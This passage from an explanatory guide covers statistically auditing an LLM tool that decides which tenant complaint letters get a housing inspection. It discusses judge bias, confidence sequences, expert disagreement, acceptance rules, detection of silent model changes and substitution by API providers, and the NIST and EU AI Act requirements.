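If 25% of the new district's letters describe hazards and the specificity is the same, the bias is 0.25 × (−0.09) ÷ 0.72, or about −3 points. The council would plan for 22% instead of 25%, and most of the missing letters would be about electrical hazards.

The shifts can be much larger than this. The paper cites an analysis of three models that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the recordings, but between 18% and 48% on the longest. Longer recordings may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause, but an agent that works in many small steps would get a score much lower than its true success rate. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured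 on the other agents gave results that ranged from 10 points too high to 19 points too low.

Comparisons between two tools are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had an acceptance gap of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The raw scores put Gemma only 13 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

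Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight and separate labels estimated a difference of +15 points, which was in the right direction, but its interval still missed the true difference. With a judge this poor, the sensible conclusion is that so few labels aren't enough to compare the models.

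Fiedler recommends estimating the acceptance gap separately for each model and treating a clear difference between the two gaps as a warning. A shared correction can still mislead when the gaps are not clearly different, as it did on mathematics questions, where it produced a significant difference between two models that were practically tied.

Grouping cases by more details, such as length and type, and correcting within each group helps only if every group has enough labels. In simulations with 48 groups, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* found that 4,800 labels from other agents still left an average error of 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own episodes cut the average error to about 2 points. The housing auditor would do better to label a modest random sample from the tower blocks than to refine a correction based on letters from elsewhere.

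### What labels add to a latent class model

A latent class model, which infers error rates from repeated verdicts, can also use a few expert labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez tested this on the judgements they had collected. Without labels, the model's estimate of the share of correct responses was off by 28.6 points on average in settings where the acceptance gap was only about 0.16. Labelling 5% of the responses (five to seven of them) cut the average error to 3.0 points.

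An auditor can't expect that much improvement in practice, because the researchers picked the labelled responses so that right and wrong ones appeared in nearly the same proportions as in the full set. An auditor can't do that before knowing which responses are correct. In the harder of their two sets, a random sample of five would contain no correct response about a quarter of the time. Where the gap was about 0.62 or 0.91, the estimates were already within 2.5 points, and labels changed little.

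Labels did not help classify individual responses. At the small gap, the AUROC for ranking right responses above wrong ones fell from 0.65 to 0.52 with 5% labelled, because six of the fifteen fits learned the ranking in reverse. It returned to 0.65 only when half the responses were labelled. A label on one letter can correct the overall count, but it provides little information about another letter if the tool gives hazards and harmless letters nearly the same pattern of verdicts.

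A simulation in which the items to label were chosen at random compares the methods more fairly. It had 500 items with ten runs each, a prevalence of 30% and 50 labels. The figures are typical errors in the estimated prevalence.

| Acceptance gap | Latent class model with labels | Prediction-powered inference | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.7 points | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 0.20 | 6.4 points | 8.9 points | 6.5 points |
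| −0.30 | 5.9 points | 10.8 points | 6.3 points |

The housing tool, with a gap of 0.72, is close to the first row, where the repeated runs add useful information. In the other rows, 50 labels alone do about as well as any of the other methods. The latent class model had an advantage throughout, because the simulated data came from that model and prediction-powered inference was the original version, with a weight of 1. Real verdicts may not follow the pattern this model assumes, in which case only prediction-powered inference and the plain count keep their guarantees.

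### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An auditor who pays for labels one at a time will want to check the results along the way, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable when used like this. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so someone who recalculates it after every label and stops when the result looks decisive has many chances to be misled. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports 200 simulated audits, each checked after every case for up to 3,000 cases. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

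A confidence sequence is a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, *all* of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. In the same simulations, the method succeeded 99.5% of the time. Its intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they allow for repeated checks. The labelled cases must still be a random sample with known chances of selection, and the tool must stay the same throughout.

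The guarantee comes from an argument about betting. Suppose the supplier claims that the tool is right on at least 90% of letters in every sizeable group, and the auditor suspects that it does worse on wiring. The auditor starts with £1 and bets on each wiring letter as if the tool were right only 70% of the time. A wrong verdict multiplies the stake by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, and a right one by 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78. If the tool is right exactly 90% of the time, the stake stays level on average:

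0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1

If the supplier's claim is true, the auditor cannot make money on average, however they choose the letters. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a £1 stake *ever* reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. Five errors in the first 14 wiring letters would turn £1 into about £25, enough to reject the claim at the usual 5% level. The auditor could have switched from damp letters to wiring letters halfway through without resetting the stake.

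Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, using a language-model tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or drug use, from clinical notes. People had already annotated 81 notes for 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The tool's answers matched the annotations 88% of the time overall, with a range of 58% to 100% across categories. The researchers set the standard at 83% agreement for every group that made up at least 5% of the cases, so the tool would meet it on average but fall short in its weakest groups.

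An automated auditor chose which items to check next using only the text and the results so far. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories without having access to the items' categories. The most successful version adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a period of searching before it found a weakness. Compared with auditors that sampled evenly across the categories, it more often rejected the claim that the tool met the standard, and it needed fewer labels to do so. Prior knowledge helped even more. In a separate test with an artificial weakness, an auditor that was given the weakness's location needed only about 15 to 25 labels.

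The auditor can't use the results of such a search to estimate the average error rate, because the search deliberately looks for failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a weak group. In their experiments, auditors with poor strategies often passed tools that had a weak group. The housing auditor therefore needs two sets of labels, a random set to estimate the error rate and a targeted set to check the groups where the tool may be dangerous.

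### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations treat the surveyor's verdict as correct. To test this assumption, the auditor can have an environmental health officer label the same 200 letters separately. Suppose the two experts disagree on 12 letters (6%), while the tool disagrees with the surveyor on 20, with the officer on 24, and with both on 16.

The natural comparison is with the 6% of letters on which the experts disagree with each other. If the tool differed from each expert about that often, there would be no sign in the labels that it was worse than a second expert. Here it differs from them about twice as often. Its error rate in the sample is 8% if it is right on all 12 disputed letters and 14% if it is wrong on all of them. This uncertainty is in addition to sampling error, and adding more letters won't reduce it.

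Agreement among experts means little unless they work independently. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, experts scored each summary twice, and in the second round they could see their colleagues' first scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may have come from experts correcting real mistakes, but an auditor who saw only the second figure would think the task much clearer than it was. Experts should discuss their judgments only after the auditor has recorded each one separately.

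Who the experts are can matter more than how well they agree. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval's 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small tasks online) had separately rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters then scored the same summaries. Across the four qualities, its scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

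The gap seems to exist because the two panels were measuring different things. The experts' ratings depended on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article it summarised. Random carelessness can't explain the gap, because one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The judge wasn't too weak to predict the crowdworkers' ratings either. The experts' average predicted them no better than the model did, and going from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times larger raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

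The usual checks would not have caught this, because both panels were internally reliable and either would have passed as a reference standard. An auditor with only the crowd's labels would have concluded that the judge was worthless. The study covers one data set and doesn't establish which panel was right or why they differed, since the panels also followed different procedures. But a figure for agreement with "humans" is incomplete without a description of who they were. If the council asks both surveyors and tenants' advisers to label letters, it should report the tool's error rate against each panel separately, not against their average.

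Some letters have more than one defensible answer. A tenant might describe a faint damp patch that hasn't grown in a year, and two careful surveyors could reasonably reach different verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). When researchers make each rater pick one answer and merge the picks into a single label, a judge can lose marks for an answer that many raters would have accepted. This can change which judge looks best. The judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several correct ratings.

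The housing auditor can ask each expert to mark every verdict they would accept, as well as the one they prefer. The auditor then counts a clear error only when the tool's verdict falls outside the accepted set. Experts should mark their verdicts before they see any of the tool's notes, because a fluent argument for leaving the damp patch alone could persuade them to accept a verdict they would otherwise have rejected.

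## Reporting the result, deciding on use and repeating the audit

After the audit, the council has to decide whether to keep using the tool to choose where inspectors visit. In a real audit nobody would know the true error rates, so the report can contain only what the auditor measured. Here the measurements come from five runs on each of 400 letters, plus 200 more letters that the surveyor labelled.

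| Item | Result | 95% interval | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version of 1 March, prompt version 4, temperature 1, repair records included | | The results apply only to this set-up |
| Dates | Letters from January to March, runs from 7 to 11 April | | Summer letters may give other rates |
| Runs | 2,000 on 400 letters, 1,000 on the 200 labelled letters | | The number of letters limits precision more than the number of runs |
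| Unclear notes | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | | They count as "no inspection", as in the council's own system |
| Coder error | 0 of 200 notes | 0% to 1.9% | Coding mistakes explain few of the wrong verdicts |
| Disagreement rate | 8.4% | 6.5% to 10.3% | A rerun would change the verdict on about one letter in 12 |
| All wrong verdicts | 20 of 200 (10%) | 6.6% to 14.9% | The true rate could be well above 10% |
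| Missed hazards | 8 of 52 (15%) | 8% to 28% | The tool exceeds the limit of 2% |
| False alarms | 12 of 148 (8%) | 5% to 14% | The tool may or may not meet the limit of 13% |
| Letters wrong on all five runs | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 1.7% to 7.0% | Rerunning the tool would not expose these errors |
| Damp hazards missed | 4 of 42 (10%) | 4% to 22% | Even on damp, the tool exceeds 2% |
| Electrical hazards missed | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17% to 69% | The tool may be much worse on wiring |
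| Gas hazards missed | No such letters | Not measured | Nothing |
| Second expert differs from surveyor | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3.5% to 10.2% | Some reference answers are open to dispute |

The error rates come from the first run on each labelled letter, and the count of consistent errors from all five.

The coder miscoded six notes in an earlier check, so the auditor revised the coder's instructions and tested it on 200 new notes, each about a different letter. The coder's true error rate could still be 1.9%. Random mistakes at that rate would make 3.7% of identical pairs look different, so the tool's own disagreement rate would be about 5% instead of 8.4%.

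Chang and Zhu recommend stating beside each score a conclusion it doesn't support. For example, an error rate of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of inspections are worthwhile. Twelve of the tool's 56 "inspect" verdicts on the labelled letters (21%) would have wasted a visit. Chang and Zhu also found a scoring program that printed a perfect 1.0 when there was nothing to score, which is why the gas row is marked "not measured".

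The gap between damp and electrical hazards could be due to chance. If the tool were equally good at both, a gap this large in that direction would appear about 4% of the time. An auditor who compared ten pairs of groups would have roughly a 30% chance of seeing at least one such gap by chance. The council should have more electrical letters labelled before it relies on the gap.

### Acceptance rules

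Suppose the supplier's contract also limits wrong verdicts to 12% of the total. The measured rate of 10% is below that, but the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, so the audit has not shown that the tool meets the limit. The tool's true rate is 13%, which is over the limit. A tool with that true rate would still have a measured rate of 12% or less in about 38% of audits of 200 letters.

A safer rule is to accept the tool only if the upper end of the interval is at or below the limit. With 200 letters and a limit of 12%, that allows at most 14 errors, and a tool with a true error rate of 13% would pass less than 1% of the time. If the lower end is above the limit, the tool has failed. Otherwise the result is undecided, as it is here. The council should settle in advance what to do about an undecided result. When a mistake can leave a family with dangerous wiring, a tool whose result is undecided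 shouldn't be making the decision.

Good tools can also fail this rule if the sample is small. A tool with a true error rate of 8%, tested on 200 letters, would pass only 36% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 470 labelled letters. Grouping the letters by how their runs split gives a narrower interval, 8% to 13.6%, which also includes 12%.

The council should apply each limit separately, so that a tool can't make up for missing many hazards by raising few false alarms. Repeated attempts make a bad tool more likely to get through, whereas requiring it to pass several tests does not. A tool with an error rate of exactly 12% would pass a single test about 1.5% of the time, but at least one of ten tests on fresh letters about 14% of the time. The report should therefore list every attempt, including those with prompts that the supplier later dropped.

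### What to do with a tool that fails

The interval for missed hazards starts at 8%, so the council doesn't need more labels to know that the tool can't decide alone. It could still use the tool in other ways, which the table compares for 1,000 letters a month at the tool's true error rates. The comparison assumes that an officer who reads a letter always judges it correctly and that reading one costs £10. As before, a missed hazard costs £3,000 and a wasted visit £150.

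| Response | Letters officers read | Hazards missed | Wasted visits | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one run | 0 | 40 | 90 | £133,500 |
| Act on the majority of five runs | 0 | 38 | 73 | £123,400 |
| Officer decides three-to-two splits | 100 | 28 | 48 | £90,600 |
| Officer reads every "no inspection" letter | 700 | 0 | 90 | £20,500 |
| Reject the tool | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | £10,000 |

Sending the split letters to an officer is much better value than voting. For £1,000 of reading, it prevents about 12 missed hazards and 42 wasted visits a month. But the officer never sees the consistent errors, such as the one about the warm socket, and the council still misses more than 25 hazards a month, against a limit of five.

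The council would need to do more than restrict the tool to letters about damp and give the rest to officers, because the tool would still miss about 10% of the damp hazards.

It would be safer to let the tool send an inspector by itself but have an officer read every letter it would otherwise leave in the repairs queue. Those letters would include 40 hazards a month, and officers could miss five of them without exceeding the limit. However, the tool would save only £3,000 of reading and cause £13,500 of wasted visits, so the council would do better without it unless reading a letter cost more than £45.

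Even then, the tool might be useful for sorting. Officers could read all 1,000 letters but start with the 300 that the tool flags, which would include 210 of the 250 hazards. The tool's mistakes would then affect only how long a tenant waits.

The case for rejecting the tool depends heavily on the assumption that officers are always right. The council should test the officers on the surveyor's 200 letters too. If they miss more hazards than the tool, replacing it with officers could make tenants less safe.

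### Noticing that the tool has changed

An accepted tool may change, since providers update models and routing without notice. The auditor can check for changes by rerunning a fixed set of letters on a schedule, with the same repair records attached each time. The tool must generate a new answer on each run rather than return a stored one.

The total number of flags can miss changes in which letters the tool flags. Suppose an update makes the tool flag 15 letters that it never flagged before and stop flagging 15 that it always flagged. The total stays at about 120 of 400, but a letter-by-letter comparison with an earlier run finds about 64 differing verdicts instead of the usual 34. The number of differing verdicts typically varies by only about five by chance. A permutation test on the old and new runs shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

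The same test works on features of the notes' text, such as length or wording. An update often changes the wording of many notes without changing a verdict, so testing the text can give an earlier warning. Only comparing the verdicts with their reference answers shows whether the change did any harm.

Frequent checks create many chances for a false alarm. If the auditor tests once a week at the 5% level and the results are independent, an unchanged tool has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Testing at 0.1% keeps the yearly chance at about 5%. Alternatively, the auditor can test at 1% and repeat the test with new runs after any alarm. An unchanged tool would then fail both tests about once in 10,000 weeks, provided that there are enough original runs to be reliable.

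Researchers have developed cheaper tests that examine only the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then compared the averages of two sets of ten responses. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.915, while comparing whole texts achieved 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year.

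They then tracked 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Hourly checks at the 5% significance level would have raised roughly 19,000 false alarms, so the researchers required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, as well as a minimum size. No provider confirmed a change, and two said they couldn't share details. Almost all the suspected changes affected open models, and none appeared at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

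Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, later described a method that needs only the output. They looked for short prompts for which two candidate first tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, since even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find them, they sent random prompts three times each and kept those whose answers differed. Comparing three new responses to each of five prompts with 50 earlier responses per prompt gave an AUROC of 0.90 on nine small models.

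The later study monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. This is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year across all eight, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The later study monitored cheaper endpoints, which may change more often, and some of the seven unconfirmed changes may have been false alarms.

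The method doesn't work where the provider fixes the temperature at 1. But the housing auditor can still use the idea by including borderline letters, such as the one about mould, in the fixed set. Small changes to the model show up most clearly in the verdicts on those letters. The set also needs letters with unanimous verdicts, to catch new consistent errors.

### Detecting a partial substitution

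A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a test comparing texts lost nearly all its power when 20% of the responses came from a substitute model. The test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm.

An auditor who can run the advertised model locally has better options. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) score one response from the provider and many local responses to the same prompt, then rank the provider's response among the local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test assumes that the auditor knows the provider's settings, so an honest provider that uses a different temperature or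 adds its own instructions could fail it.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such differences. It measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, then finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the responses together, while a substitute model leaves some responses surprising even at that temperature. The test counts these responses and compares the number with the counts from honest configurations.

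When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of the two older tests, adjusted to allow for the same honest differences, never detected it in the main tests with short responses. Across 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At the endpoint with the highest rate, weekly tests would raise three or four false alarms a year. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

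These two tests need the model's weights, so an auditor can't use them on a closed model. They also can't detect a change in the council's own prompt or records, so the auditor still needs the fixed letters to check for that.

### When to repeat the audit

After a confirmed change, the auditor can run the new version of the tool on the same 200 letters without paying for new labels, because the surveyor's answers depend only on the letters. The test is no longer fair once someone has used those letters to improve the prompt.

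The fixed set also can't show that the letters tenants send have changed. If the tool flags a larger share of incoming letters but gives the same verdicts as before on the fixed set, tenants are probably writing about different problems. The auditor therefore needs labels for new letters too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends that people check a random sample by default wherever there is money for it, with panels of models only as a supplement. Labelling fifty letters a quarter would give 200 a year, but the auditor can pool them into one error rate only if the tool hasn't changed during that time.

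### What official texts require

The US standards agency NIST describes its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), as an addition to evaluators' methods. According to its announcement, there is no single formula for measuring performance. Evaluators should say whether a score applies only to the test questions or to all similar questions, use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

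The report demonstrates one such model, a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods, often with narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions more consistently on one set.

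All this helps an auditor analyse existing scores, but the housing auditor still has to produce the reference answers, choose the number of letters and decide with the council how many errors are too many. In March 2026, NIST published a separate report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical thresholds. A supplier could declare the housing tool's overall error rate of 13% without stating that the tool misses 16% of hazards.

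"Consistently" here seems to refer to performance over time. A tool with an error rate of 13% every month could meet that requirement even if 8.4% of letters got a different verdict on a rerun. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and "inconsistencies", which might cover changing verdicts, but it gives no method for measuring them. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

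The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under EU product-safety law. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The article on existing systems doesn't specify whether a provider's unannounced model update counts as a significant change. An auditor who reruns a fixed set of letters could at least show roughly when the tool's behaviour changed.
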